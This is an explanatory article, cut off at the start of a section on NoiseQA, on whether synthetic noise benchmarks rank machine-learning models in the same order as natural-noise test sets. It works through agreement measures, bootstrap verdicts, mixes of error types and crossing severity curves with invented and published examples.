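# Can synthetic noise benchmarks replace natural-noise test sets for ranking models?

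## Natural noise, synthetic noise and how two rankings are compared

A noise benchmark is a test set whose inputs contain errors, such as misspelled questions, badly transcribed speech or foggy street photographs. Most standard test sets contain clean text and clear pictures, so developers use noise benchmarks to see how a machine-learning model performs on what people and devices actually send it. The errors are either natural noise, which arises while people, devices or upstream software produce the input, or synthetic noise, which a program called a noise generator creates by damaging clean inputs.

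Deployed products have to handle natural noise, but many developers have only synthetic noise to test with. For example, a team may be choosing among four language models for a help page. Customers will type their questions on phones and make typos, but the team has no real customer messages with correct answers attached. It can instead download a standard set of questions, run a script that adds wrong keystrokes at random, and pick the model that scores highest. That choice will be right if the same model would also score highest on real typos, even if all four synthetic scores are ten points too low.

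This team judges a synthetic test by how closely its ranking of models matches the ranking on natural noise. That requires a clear definition of natural noise and a way to measure agreement between two rankings.

### Making a test set of each kind

*NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021) built a synthetic and a natural test set of typing errors from the same 1,190 questions about Wikipedia passages. For the synthetic version, a noise generator gives each word a 25% chance of having one letter replaced with its neighbour in the same keyboard row, so "What has a Lama determined to do?" becomes "Wjat has a Lsma determined yo do?" For the natural version, three annotators retyped the questions. They could see the original question but not their own typing, which kept them from going back to fix slips.

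Newer generators imitate typing more closely. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, a generator that uses the keyboard layouts of twelve languages. It picks words with a probability proportional to the square root of their length, because long words attract more typos, and it is more likely to edit letters late in the word. It then replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds a letter, drops a letter, or transposes two adjacent letters. It transposes only letters that a touch typist would hit with different hands. Once a word has a typo, its chance of getting another halves. Zhao and colleagues asked at least 15 people per language whether the typos in sample sentences looked natural. English judges accepted 10.0 of 15 MulTypo sentences on average, against 4.8 of 15 from a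 generator that made the same four edits without regard to the keyboard, and MulTypo did better in every language except Arabic. These judgements are good evidence about how the typos look, but they can't show whether the typos would rank models as real ones do.

For speech, the generator is a text-to-speech engine. *Synthetic Twins* (Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues, 2026) used Turkish sentences that volunteers had read aloud on their own devices for Common Voice, a public speech collection. It had text-to-speech engines read the same sentences and ran speech recognizers on both versions. Because the words in each pair of recordings are the same, any difference in a recognizer's performance on the two comes from the voice, the equipment, the room or the manner of reading.

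*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) surveys road datasets, including Foggy Cityscapes and RainCityscapes, which add synthetic fog or rain to clear-weather photographs. For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) drove around Switzerland for several days with a camera at the windshield and selected 4,006 images of real fog, night, rain and snow.

ACDC also shows what makes a natural-noise test set expensive. Sakaridis and colleagues had to record one adverse condition at a time, so they could film fog only by day and without rain or snow. They kept only the stretches where the fog or rain was intense. Annotators then assigned almost every pixel of every image to a class such as road, car or person, which took 3.3 hours per image on average, or about 13,000 hours for the whole set. Sakaridis and colleagues also drove each route a second time in clear daylight and matched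 the two recordings by satellite position. The annotators used the clear pictures to label things that the fog had hidden.

A noise generator provides nearly all of this without extra work. The input already exists, the clean counterpart is the original file, and the old label still applies as long as the noise doesn't change the right answer. A typo in a number can change the answer to an arithmetic question. MulTypo therefore leaves numbers alone, and Zhao and colleagues concede that this makes the noise slightly less realistic, since people mistype numbers too.

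Natural test sets are hard to collect outside the image domain too. Tuncer and colleagues note that recorded test speech is expensive, depends on the speakers' consent and is scarce for most languages. A natural test set for translation needs sentences containing writers' real mistakes, along with correct translations of what the writers meant. Belinkov and Bisk (2017) had no such collection for *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, and their workaround started a disagreement over terminology that still makes the literature hard to read.

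### Where natural noise ends

Belinkov and Bisk took French and German errors from the edit histories of Wikipedia, where one person writes a mistake and another corrects it. They took Czech errors, and some of the German ones, from texts by language learners. From these errors they built a look-up table of the wrong forms people had written for each correct word. A program then went through a separate set of transcribed talks and replaced every word that had an entry, choosing at random when there were several wrong forms. Belinkov and Bisk call the result natural noise because people made the errors. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) uses the term in the same way for misspellings from similar sources.

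Ravichander and colleagues also used the technique, with Wikipedia's list of common English misspellings. They classify the technique as synthetic because it takes the errors out of their original context.

By the definition at the start of this section, misspellings from a look-up table are synthetic, because a program adds them to a clean input. The table does preserve wrong forms that people actually produce, including those that come from not knowing the spelling, which a program that replaces letters with their keyboard neighbours will rarely produce. But the program decides which sentences get these forms and how often errors occur. In the French source, most corrections concerned accents, homophones and verb endings, and a writer picks the wrong verb ending because of the subject before it. In another sentence, the same wrong ending may be a mistake that nobody would make. The error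 rate is also unrealistic. About 40% of the words in the German test set had an entry in the table and so came out wrong, whereas the annotators who retyped questions for Ravichander and colleagues got about 9% of the words wrong.

The disagreement continues in recent work. Borenstein (2025), in *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science*, finds no generally accepted definition of noise itself. He contrasts an older definition, which covers any departure from "the intended, correct or original text", with later works that also count informal expressions, irrelevant passages or a mixture of languages. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, present a suite of "real human input errors", but fixed rules and a language model produce every error. As a useful control, one of their programs hits a neighbouring key and another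 puts in a random letter, at the same rate. Across five language models, accuracy fell by 3.1 points with the neighbouring key and 3.6 with the random letter. The difference is statistically detectable, but making the typos more realistic changed accuracy by only half a point.

Image researchers distinguish natural from synthetic differently. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a change of test set natural if it uses only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone has modified existing images to test robustness. The look-up misspellings would be synthetic under that rule. The natural category also includes much that is not noise. One of their natural test sets, ImageNetV2, came from other researchers repeating the collection of ImageNet, the standard set of labelled photographs. Another, ImageNet-A, consists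 of photographs that one particular model had misclassified. Neither set is about fog or camera shake. A natural shift in an image study may therefore be a change in what people photographed.

It is easier to think of natural and synthetic noise as ends of a scale than as two separate categories. A dataset's position on the scale depends on how large a part people played in making its errors, and under what conditions.

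| Test input | Who makes the error | Who decides where it falls | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random letter changes | Program | Program | Any trace of human typing |
| Keyboard-aware typos | Program, using a model of typing | Program | Mistakes from not knowing a spelling |
| Misspellings from a look-up table | People, in other texts | Program | The sentence that led to the mistake |
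| Synthesized speech through a recognizer | Recognizer | Recognizer | Human voices, rooms and microphones |
| Retyped questions | Typist | Typist | The typist's own wording and corrections |
| Questions read aloud | Reader and recognizer | Reader and recognizer | Hesitation, rephrasing, the reader's own question |
| Spontaneous errors | Writer or speaker | Writer or speaker | Often a label or a clean counterpart |

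The two rows on retyping and reading aloud warrant some caution, because neither method observes a user who wants an answer. Both produce natural noise in the sense that the error arises while a person produces that particular input. However, annotators who copy a question from the screen can see the correct spelling, so they seldom make the common error of misspelling an unfamiliar name. They also cannot correct themselves, so the text keeps slips that a user would have deleted. People who read a written question into a microphone have real accents and real microphones, but their recordings lack the hesitations and self-corrections of spontaneous speech.

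The most natural noise consists of errors that people made while writing for their own purposes. *GitHub Typo Corpus* (Hagiwara and Mita, 2019) collects misspellings and grammatical errors, along with their corrections, from the edit histories of GitHub, a website where programmers keep and revise their files. The corrected text serves as the clean version. The sample is still not neutral, because it includes only mistakes that somebody noticed and fixed. The corrections also don't come with translations or answers, so a team that wanted to rank translation systems on these sentences would have to obtain translations first.

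### Three claims a synthetic test can support

A synthetic test could match a natural test in three separate ways. It could put the models in the same order, give each model the same score, or make each model fail on the same inputs.

Tuncer and colleagues divided the question in much the same way and set a pass mark for each part before computing any results. They scored recognizers by word error rate (WER), the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. For order, they required a Kendall's tau (defined in the next part of this section) of at least 0.80, and at least 90% of the recognizer pairs with a significant difference had to keep their order. For scores, the synthetic and real WERs had to be within 2 points of each other for at least 80% of the recognizers. For failing inputs, they compared how hard each sentence was in its synthetic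 and real versions. They required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 and false alarms in at most 20% of cases, where a false alarm is an error that a recognizer makes only on the synthetic version.

They also tested calibration, which corrects wrong scores. If a synthetic test is too easy by a consistent amount, a regression line can predict real error rates from synthetic ones. The check is to fit the line on all recognizers but one, predict the real error rate of the one left out, and repeat this for each recognizer. Tuncer and colleagues accepted an average prediction error of 3 points. Calibration needs real scores for at least some models, so a team with none cannot use it.

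In practice, one of the three claims can be true while another is false. If every model loses eight more points to synthetic noise than to natural noise, the synthetic scores are wrong but the ranking is correct. A model can also fail on a tenth of the inputs in both tests, but on entirely different inputs. The synthetic score is then correct, but anyone who uses the synthetic failures to decide what to fix will fix the wrong things. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with drone photographs, the ranking held while scores and false detections changed a good deal.

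Identical synthetic and real scores give the same ranking, but nearly identical scores may not if the models are close together. If two models are half a point apart, one-point errors in opposite directions are enough to swap them, and errors of that size pass the 2-point rule above. A study that reports a small gap between synthetic and real scores has therefore not shown that the two rankings agree.

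### Measuring the agreement of two orders

One invented example illustrates all the measures. It gives the percentage of correct answers for four models on a clean test, a synthetic noise test and a natural noise test.

| Model | Clean | Synthetic noise | Natural noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| B | 91 | 72 | 78 |
| C | 88 | 74 | 76 |
| D | 70 | 40 | 50 |

The models rank A, B, C, D on natural noise and C, B, A, D on synthetic noise. A team with only the synthetic test would pick C, and its users would get 76% correct answers instead of the 80% they would have got with A.

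Kendall's tau compares the two orders pair by pair. Four models form six pairs. For each pair one asks whether both tests prefer the same model. Write P for the number of pairs that the tests order alike, Q for the number that they order oppositely, and n for the number of models. If no two models tie,

τ = (P − Q) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Both tests rank A, B and C above D, so P = 3. They order the pairs A and B, A and C, and B and C differently, so Q = 3. This gives τ = (3 − 3)/6 = 0. A τ of 1 means the two rankings are the same, −1 means one is the exact reverse of the other, and 0 is the average for random shuffling.

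Synthetic Ranking Agreement expresses the same count as a share. Jordon, Yoon and van der Schaar (2018), in *Measuring the quality of Synthetic data for use in competitions*, proposed it for a hospital or similar body that wants outside researchers to develop a prediction method for its data but cannot let them see the data. The researchers get an artificial dataset, and what matters is that the better method on the artificial data is also the better one on the real data. With R for a model's real score and S for its synthetic score,

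SRA = (number of ordered pairs i ≠ j with (Rᵢ − Rⱼ)(Sᵢ − Sⱼ) > 0) / (k(k − 1))

where k is the number of models. The product is positive exactly when both differences have the same sign. Jordon and colleagues read the result as the probability that a comparison on synthetic data is correct. In the example it is 3 out of 6, or 0.5. Without ties the two measures carry the same information, since SRA = (τ + 1)/2, and the pass mark of τ = 0.80 amounts to 90% of pairs in the right order. An SRA of 0.5 sounds like half a success, but coin flips would do as well.

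In the original definition, a method's real score comes from training and testing it on real data, and its synthetic score comes from training and testing it on artificial data. A noise benchmark changes only the test and leaves the models as they are, but the calculation is the same. A finding by Jordon and colleagues also carries over. Using twelve prediction methods and a heart failure dataset, they flipped a growing share of the labels at random, which makes prediction harder for every method. Ranking agreement did not fall steadily as the noise grew, so data can become much less like the original without a matching loss of agreement.

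Both measures depend on the model panel, the set of models being ranked. Jordon and colleagues warn against filling a panel with variants of one method, because a single quirk of the synthetic data can then produce many wrong pairs or many right ones. With a small panel, the two rankings can also agree by chance. Four models can be ranked in 24 different orders, so a worthless synthetic test still has about a 4% chance of matching the natural order exactly and a 17% chance of getting at least five of the six pairs right. Each pair also has a large effect on tau in a small panel. With four models, one flipped pair lowers tau from 1 to 0.67. The full panel of Tuncer and colleagues has 19 recognizers, which form 171 pairs, and 17 of those pairs can flip before tau drops below 0.80.

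Neither measure depends on where in the ranking a swap happens, but only a swap at the top can lead the team to pick a worse model. For a single choice, a more direct measure is how far the chosen model scores below the best one on the natural test, which in the example is the 4 points between A and C.

Many studies report Pearson's correlation coefficient:

r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √(Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² · Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²)

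where R̄ and S̄ are the mean scores. It measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when one plots synthetic scores against natural ones. It does not measure order. For the four invented models r is 0.98, which most readers would take for excellent agreement, while the synthetic test ranks the three serious candidates exactly backwards. The cause is model D. It is far worse than the others on both tests, and its distance from the rest dominates the sums. Take D out and r falls to −1. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* is a case to read with this in mind: *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) gives a largely positive answer for models that label street scenes, on the strength of a high correlation in mean performance. A high correlation does rule out some bad outcomes, such as a hopeless model that looks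 good on synthetic data. It says little about rivals with similar scores, and those are the ones a team has trouble choosing between.

Effective robustness answers yet another question. Taori and colleagues wanted to know whether a training trick makes a model sturdier or merely better all round. They give the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model wins on the shifted test, but it loses 14 points on the way and the first loses only 5. To separate the two effects they define

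ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the clean accuracy of model f, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted data, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model with clean accuracy x. β comes from a straight line fitted to the scores of models with no special robustness training, after a logit transformation, log(p/(1 − p)), that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A model on the line has ρ = 0.

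Suppose that ordinary models score 13 points lower on the natural noise test than on the clean one. Then A has an effective robustness of 80 − 77 = 3 points, B has 0, C has 1 and D has −7. C now ranks above B, although B answers more of the noisy questions correctly. That is the right result for a researcher studying training methods, but the team with the help page should still prefer B, because its users notice correct answers, not how a model's score compares with what its clean score predicted. Synthetic and natural effective robustness can therefore be weakly related even when the two kinds of test rank models by accuracy in much the same order, and these two findings are easy to confuse. Taori and colleagues warn that effective robustness alone does not make a training method useful, since a method can raise ρ while lowering both accuracies.

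### The bootstrap and the three verdicts

The scores are estimates, because a test set is a sample and another thousand questions would have given slightly different scores. When two models swap places between the rankings, the swap may reflect a real difference between synthetic and natural noise, or only chance in which questions were sampled.

The bootstrap is the usual tool for telling a real difference between two models from chance. A program draws 1,000 inputs at random with replacement from a test set of 1,000, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It scores both models on this new set and records the difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded differences form an interval that indicates how far the margin between the models could move by chance.

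In their main experiment, Zhi and colleagues repeated the draw 10,000 times, using the same images for every model within each draw. Models tend to fail on the same hard inputs, so a draw with many of them lowers both scores without changing the margin much. Suppose models A and B are tested on 1,000 natural inputs. Only A is right on 80, only B is right on 60, and on the rest they are both right or both wrong. A leads by 2 points, with an interval from about −0.3 to 4.3. A separate draw for each model would widen the interval to between −1.6 and 5.6. The natural and synthetic sets need separate draws if their images are unrelated. Where each synthetic recording has a human counterpart, as with the Turkish sentences, one can draw sentences and include both versions of each.

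Zhi and colleagues then classify every pair of models as preserved, reversed or unresolved. A pair is preserved if the natural and synthetic intervals both exclude zero and lie on the same side of it, and reversed if both exclude zero but lie on opposite sides. It is unresolved if either interval includes zero.

In the example, A's lead over B is unresolved whatever the synthetic test shows, because the interval for that lead on the natural test includes zero. With four thousand natural inputs in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between 0.8 and 3.2 points, and the comparison could be resolved. A and C differ by 4 points in opposite directions on the two tests, so their order would count as reversed if both tests were large enough. The order of D relative to each of A, B and C is clearly preserved.

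An unresolved pair counts neither for nor against the synthetic test. A test set of a few dozen natural inputs will therefore produce hardly any reversals, because it can resolve hardly any pairs. The absence of reversals is reassuring only if a good number of pairs are preserved. Each interval also has a 5% risk of missing the true margin, so a panel with dozens of pairs will produce some false verdicts. Tuncer and colleagues correct for multiple comparisons before they declare a pass, whereas Zhi and colleagues use uncorrected 95% intervals.

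Resampling, though, cannot show what a noise generator leaves out. If the generator never merges two words, no sample drawn from its output will contain merged words, and the interval will be just as narrow as if it did merge them.

### The baseline of clean accuracy

Instead of running a synthetic noise test, a team can pick the model with the best clean accuracy, which it has already measured. This often works well. When Taori and colleagues plotted 78 ordinary image models, clean accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. A synthetic test that only reproduces the clean ranking will agree with the natural ranking as well as clean accuracy does, without adding any information from the noise.

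A high tau between synthetic and natural scores is weak evidence unless it is compared with the tau between clean and natural scores for the same panel. This matters most when the panel mixes strong and weak models. A model from five years ago will lose to a current one on clean text, random typos and real typos, and every such pair raises tau whether or not the synthetic noise is realistic. The noise test can add information where clean scores are close, as with two of the models in *NoiseQA* that scored nearly the same on clean questions but differed once the questions contained errors.

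In the invented example, the clean test ranks the models B, A, C, D. This order matches the natural test on five of the six pairs, for a tau of 0.67, against 0 for the synthetic test. The synthetic order differs from the clean order on two pairs, A with C and B with C, and the natural test agrees with the clean order on both. The team would have done better to skip the typo script and pick B, losing 2 points instead of 4.

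## When the order of models must survive a change of noise, and when it can flip

Natural and synthetic tests often contain some of the same errors in different proportions. People typing on phones hit wrong keys, leave out letters and spell words by ear, whereas a simple typo script may only simulate wrong keys. The synthetic test will still rank two models correctly if one of them handles every kind of error better. If each model handles some kinds better than the other does, the ranking depends on the proportions.

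### Scores as weighted averages over error types

Suppose for the moment that every noisy input contains exactly one error. Write wₜ for the share of inputs whose error is of type t, and aₜ(M) for the accuracy of model M on those inputs. The model's score on the whole test is then

S(M) = Σₜ wₜ aₜ(M)

and the gap between two models is

S(A) − S(B) = Σₜ wₜ (aₜ(A) − aₜ(B))

Changing the mix changes only the shares wₜ, and the gap is linear in them. If A is at least as accurate as B on every type, no term in the sum is negative, so A cannot fall behind under any mix. If each model is better on some type, the order can flip, because a test made up entirely of one type favours whichever model is better on that type.

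The next table gives invented scores for two models other than A and B from the previous section. A key swap replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, and a phonetic misspelling writes a word as it sounds, such as "fone" for "phone".

| Error type | Natural share | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key swap | 30% | 80 | 74 | +6 |
| Omitted letter | 35% | 70 | 70 | 0 |
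| Phonetic misspelling | 35% | 60 | 72 | −12 |

A beats B by 80 to 74 on a test of key swaps alone, but B wins by 71.9 to 69.5 on the natural mix. If k is the share of key swaps and p is the share of phonetic misspellings, A's lead is 6k − 12p points, so B wins once p exceeds half of k. Omissions don't affect which model wins, but they shrink the gap. If 90% of the errors were omissions and the rest were split evenly, B would lead by only 0.3 points, and a test would need very many inputs to detect that.

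Giving every error type in a benchmark equal weight is also a choice of mix. In the example, equal weights put B ahead by 72 to 70, which happens to be the correct order. If users' errors were 70% key swaps, 10% omissions and 20% phonetic misspellings, A would be the better model by 1.8 points, but B would still rank first on the equally weighted benchmark.

Error-free messages can count as one more type. Suppose A scores 85 on clean messages and B scores 84. If more than about 71% of messages are clean, A gives more correct answers overall, even though B is better on the noisy ones.

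A team that records accuracy separately for each type can calculate the score for any mix afterwards. The test therefore does not have to contain the types in their natural proportions, though the team needs to know those proportions to calculate the score on natural noise. The section on training experiments gives measured proportions for German, and the section on simulating one's own error sources explains how a team can estimate them from its own data.

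### Models that are right on the same inputs

The same reasoning applies to single inputs as to error types, which are groups of inputs. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, say that one model dominates another if it is right on every input that the other gets right. A dominating model stays ahead however the inputs are reweighted. Real models fall short of this, so Mania and Sra measure the share of inputs on which the less accurate model is right and the more accurate one is wrong, which they call the dominance probability. Among 66 ImageNet models from 2020 or earlier, it was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of the pairs. It was smaller for pairs with a larger accuracy gap.

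Mania and Sra show with an example that the order of two models can flip when dominance is weak. One model has 60% accuracy, the other has 70%, and they make mistakes independently. The weaker model alone is right on 18% of the inputs, and the stronger model alone on 28%. Reweighting the inputs by about as much as ImageNet differs from ImageNetV2, the repeat collection, changes these shares to 25.7% and 18.4%. The weaker model is then more accurate, at 64.6% to 57.3%.

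In that comparison of the two ImageNet sets, groups of inputs lost up to 31% of their weight or gained up to 38%, ignoring a small extra allowance in the definition. Under limits like these, the order of two models stays the same if the stronger one's lead is larger than the dominance probability. If the dominance probability is 5%, a lead of 6 points would survive, but a lead of 2 points might not.

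This is reassuring for shifts that mostly change how often familiar pictures appear. But a noise generator creates inputs unlike any in the clean set, so a model that nearly dominates another on clean photographs may lose that advantage on noisy ones.

### Severity curves that cross

Accuracy usually falls as noise gets stronger, but some models lose it faster than others. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, approximate the accuracy of model i at severity s by a straight line, pᵢ − ρᵢs, where pᵢ is its clean accuracy and ρᵢ is the accuracy it loses per unit of severity. Two such lines meet at

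s* = (pᵢ − pⱼ) / (ρᵢ − ρⱼ)

which is the gap in clean accuracy divided by the gap in slopes. The order flips at s* if the model that starts ahead also loses accuracy faster.

A synthetic test can easily land on the wrong side of that point. In *NoiseQA*, the generator made errors in 25% of words and the typists in about 9%. If one model scores 90 on clean text and loses 1 point for each percent of words with an error, and another scores 86 and loses 0.7 points, their scores are equal at an error rate of about 13%. The first model scores higher at the human rate, 81 to 79.7, but the second scores higher at the generator's rate, 68.5 to 65. The synthetic test would pick the wrong model even if its errors were perfect copies of human ones, because it has too many of them.

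Flips of this kind are common among real image models. Kim and colleagues added Gaussian noise, an independent random change to each pixel, to ImageNet pictures and tested 1,174 pretrained models. One vision transformer comes in a version for images 384 pixels wide and a version for 224. The 384-pixel version leads by 81.1% to 79.2% on clean images but trails by 60.2% to 62.2% on noisy ones. If accuracy fell linearly with noise severity, the two versions would tie at about half the tested severity. Even a lead of more than nine points can reverse. Another transformer in their results drops from 84.2% on clean images to 54.9% on noisy ones, while a different model drops only from 74.9% to 58.4%.

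Kim and colleagues trace much of this to how a model processes the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, and a larger patch combines more pixels, so independent random changes tend to cancel out. Doubling the patch width leaves a quarter of the noise energy. Shrinking the image from 384 to 224 pixels, with proper smoothing, leaves about a third. The constants that rescale pixel values before the image enters the model can also affect the result. Kim and colleagues changed these constants in one model that had learned from captioned images, then trained it further to recognize birds. It scored 65.1% on noisy images, compared with 57.8% with the original constants, and gained only 1.5 points on clean ones.

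A ranking under Gaussian noise therefore partly reflects patch size and image size. That is useful if the natural noise is camera sensor grain in poor light. Fog changes neighbouring pixels in much the same way, so averaging them does not remove it, and there is no reason to expect the same models to move up the ranking. Kim and colleagues limit their conclusions to Gaussian noise and list weather among the things they did not cover.

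Noise can make two models swap ranks only if it changes their scores by different amounts, and by enough to close the gap between them. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) reports that ten vision-language models kept nearly the same accuracy on a test of spatial and physical reasoning at four levels of image grain. Each model's accuracy changed far less than accuracy differed between models, so most of the ranking had to survive. But the clean test would have given practically the same ranking, so the noisy versions added little.

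Natural noise comes at many severities at once. Each severity can count as a separate noise type in the weighted average, so a model that is more accurate than another at every severity ranks higher under any mixture of them. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026) builds this requirement into an index. It fits S-shaped curves to the effect of growing noise and gives the top score only to a curve that is more robust than all the others over the whole range. A curve that crosses others gets credit for part of the range. The index removes differences in vertical scale before comparing the curves' shapes, so a team choosing a model would still have to compare accuracies.

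The S shape matters because the curves flatten at both ends, where a straight line would not fit. On multiple-choice questions with four options, noise that makes the text unreadable pushes every model towards 25% accuracy, and the ranking there is mostly luck. The ranking is also mostly luck when every model solves a task 99% of the time under mild noise. A synthetic test with a severity near either end can disagree with a natural one even if no curves cross, because it no longer separates the models.

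### Errors that occur together or depend on the sentence

The weighted average assumed one error per input, but real messages often contain several. A model's accuracy on two errors together is not determined by its accuracy on each alone. For instance, a model may correct a misspelled word from the words around it, but fail when one of those words also contains an error.

Suppose that two models do equally well on clean messages, and that key swaps and phonetic misspellings each appear in 10% of all messages. Model A leads by 3 points on messages with only a key swap and by 2 points on messages with only a phonetic misspelling, but it trails model B by 20 points on messages with both. A generator that adds the two errors independently puts both into 1% of messages and each one alone into 9%, so A wins by 0.25 points overall. If the same hurried writers tend to make both errors, half the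 messages with one error may also contain the other. Both errors then appear in 5% of messages and each one alone in 5%, so B wins by 0.75 points. The order flips even though each error is equally frequent in the two cases and A is better on each error separately.

In principle, treating each combination of errors as its own type fixes the formula. But three kinds of error give seven combinations, and ten kinds give 1,023, most of them too rare to measure. Copying whole patterns of errors from real messages is more practical than estimating a share for each combination.

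The position of an error can matter as much as its type. The average aₜ(M) depends on which sentences and words contain the errors, and people and programs distribute errors differently. In the first example, A scores 60 on phonetic misspellings and B scores 72. Suppose half of these errors fall on names, where A scores 45 and B scores 72, and half on ordinary words, where A scores 75 and B scores 72. A look-up table built from a list of common misspellings will contain few names. If it contains none, A can still score almost 3 points higher than B on a synthetic test with the same share of phonetic misspellings as natural noise, even though B is better on natural noise.

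A generator that leaves out a feature of natural errors, such as the names here, distorts the comparison only if that feature hurts some models more than others.

### How much mismatch a comparison can tolerate

These examples suggest that two models with a wide gap between their scores should keep their order across test sets whose differences would flip the order of two closely matched models. Researchers studying artificial training data have proved a version of this. In *Synthetic Data*, a Royal Society explainer, Jordon, Houssiau and colleagues (2022) say that one goal for synthetic data is to rank models in the same order as real data, but they still advise evaluating any final tool on real data.

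Xu, Sun and Cheng (2023), in *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation*, compare two classes of model, for example linear classifiers and neural networks. Let R be a model's error rate on real data. For class i, let fᵢ be the best model that training on unlimited real data could produce, and f̃ᵢ the best that training on unlimited synthetic data could produce. The comparison is consistent if

(R(f₁) − R(f₂)) · (R(f̃₁) − R(f̃₂)) > 0

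so that the same class wins after either kind of training. All four error rates refer to real data.

Suppose the lowest error rate achievable on real data is 16% for class 1 and 10% for class 2. If training on synthetic data raises class 2's error rate to 14%, class 2 still ranks first, because class 1 cannot get below 16%. In general, the order stays the same if synthetic training raises the better class's error rate by less than the gap between the two classes' lowest error rates.

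The main theorem turns this into a condition on the data:

Φ₁ − K · Φ₂^(d²/(d+1)²) ≥ E

Here Φᵢ is the error rate of class i's best model minus that of the best possible classifier, and E grows with the mistakes in the synthetic labels. K and d depend on how much the real and synthetic inputs differ. As the inputs become more alike, K and the exponent approach 1, and the left side becomes the plain gap between the classes. The two distributions need not be identical, and a large enough gap can make up for poor labels.

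This guarantee is extremely cautious. In one illustration, real inputs become steadily more common from one end of an interval to the other, while synthetic inputs become steadily less common. The theorem's formula then requires Φ₂ to be below about 0.00002 percentage points when Φ₁ is 10 percentage points, even with perfect labels.

In a simulation in the same paper, Xu, Sun and Cheng trained four versions of a linear classifier on mixtures of real inputs and inputs spread evenly over the whole range. With only 20% real inputs, and labels from a random forest, the version that matched the true relationship beat each of the others in all 100 repetitions. Among the remaining pairs, one with a fairly wide gap kept its order in 60 repetitions and a closer one in 32. Those figures rose to 100 and 96 with 80% real inputs. With 20% real inputs, the closer pair kept its order less than half the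 time, so the mismatch was pushing it toward the wrong order, and repeating the test would not have helped.

In a noise benchmark, unlike in this setting, the models are already trained and only the test changes, so the theorem's constants do not apply. The benchmark also lacks a safeguard of the training setting, where the weaker class cannot do better than its own best result on real data. The synthetic errors may be unusually hard for the better model and unusually easy for the weaker one, and both effects narrow the gap between them.

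Two models keep their order as long as the mismatch between synthetic and natural noise changes the gap between them by less than the gap itself. This limit is easy to calculate when the mismatch is a wrong mix of error types. In the first example, A's lead ranges from +6 to −12 points depending on the error type, a spread of 18 points, so moving 1% of the inputs from one type to another changes the gap by at most 0.18 points. B leads by 2.4 points on the natural mix, so the synthetic mix can have about 13% of its inputs in the wrong type before the order can flip.

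### Tests that favour models resembling the generator

A mismatch is most dangerous when it systematically favors particular models. Van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023) found such a case in *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*, using tables of medical records. They trained a neural network to generate artificial records from a prostate cancer dataset, trained seven types of prediction model on these records, and tested the models on both artificial and real ones. They measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random positive case than to a random negative one.

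On real records, logistic regression ranked first with an AUC of 0.869, followed by a small neural network, a random forest and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. On artificial records the order was reversed, with XGBoost first at 0.885. A team relying on the artificial test would have picked XGBoost, which scored 0.838 on real records. The results varied widely over the 20 runs, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.19, so some of the swaps may be due to chance.

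van Breugel and colleagues explain the reversal by the generator's mistakes. A complex model can learn them from the artificial training records and is then rewarded for them on the artificial test records. They also expect the advantage to be greatest for models built like the generator, though they hedge this in a footnote. The evidence for that part is mixed. The deep neural network, which should resemble the generator most, rose only from seventh place to fifth, while XGBoost gained the most. Testing each model on records from separately trained generators restored the real order of all seven, which supports the view that shared mistakes between training and test data caused the problem.

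Developers now use language models to write test inputs, which raises a similar concern. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in four languages with little training data, including Bemba and Aymara. Each model then translated all the texts into English. When an independent program scored the translations, each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher, out of three, on its own texts than on the other two models' texts. When the model that wrote the texts also judged the translations, its advantage grew to 0.26–0.55 places, and each model came first on its own benchmark.

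A likely reason is that models repeat a few patterns in languages they know poorly, and each model is good at translating its own patterns. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues expect the effect to be small in major languages. They consider such tests reliable when the models differ greatly in quality, for example when a leading model writes the test for much weaker ones. The bias can also work against the model that wrote the test. *Silencer* (2025) found self-bias in mathematics and language understanding too, but some models did systematically worse on generated benchmarks.

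In both studies, a language model wrote the inputs from scratch. Having a model add typos to human questions keeps the human wording, which should leave less room for bias. But the model will tend to produce misspellings that were common in its training data, and it may be unusually good at handling those. A team can check for this by having each candidate model add noise to the same questions and seeing whether any model ranks higher on its own noise than on the others'. Without such a check, it is safer to use a generator unrelated to any of the candidates.

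## Text experiments that put the same questions through both kinds of noise

Measuring how far existing noise generators miss their target requires an experiment that gives several models the same questions with both kinds of noise, so that only the errors differ. *NoiseQA*, the 2021 study that supplied the earlier example of typing errors, is one of the few that do this for text. Ravichander and colleagues built it around three interfaces through which a question can reach a question-answering system: a speech recognizer, a translation engine and a keyboard.

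### Three interfaces and four models

Each of the 1,190 questions comes with a Wikipedia passage, and the model has to pick out the words in the passage that answer it. Only the question contains noise.

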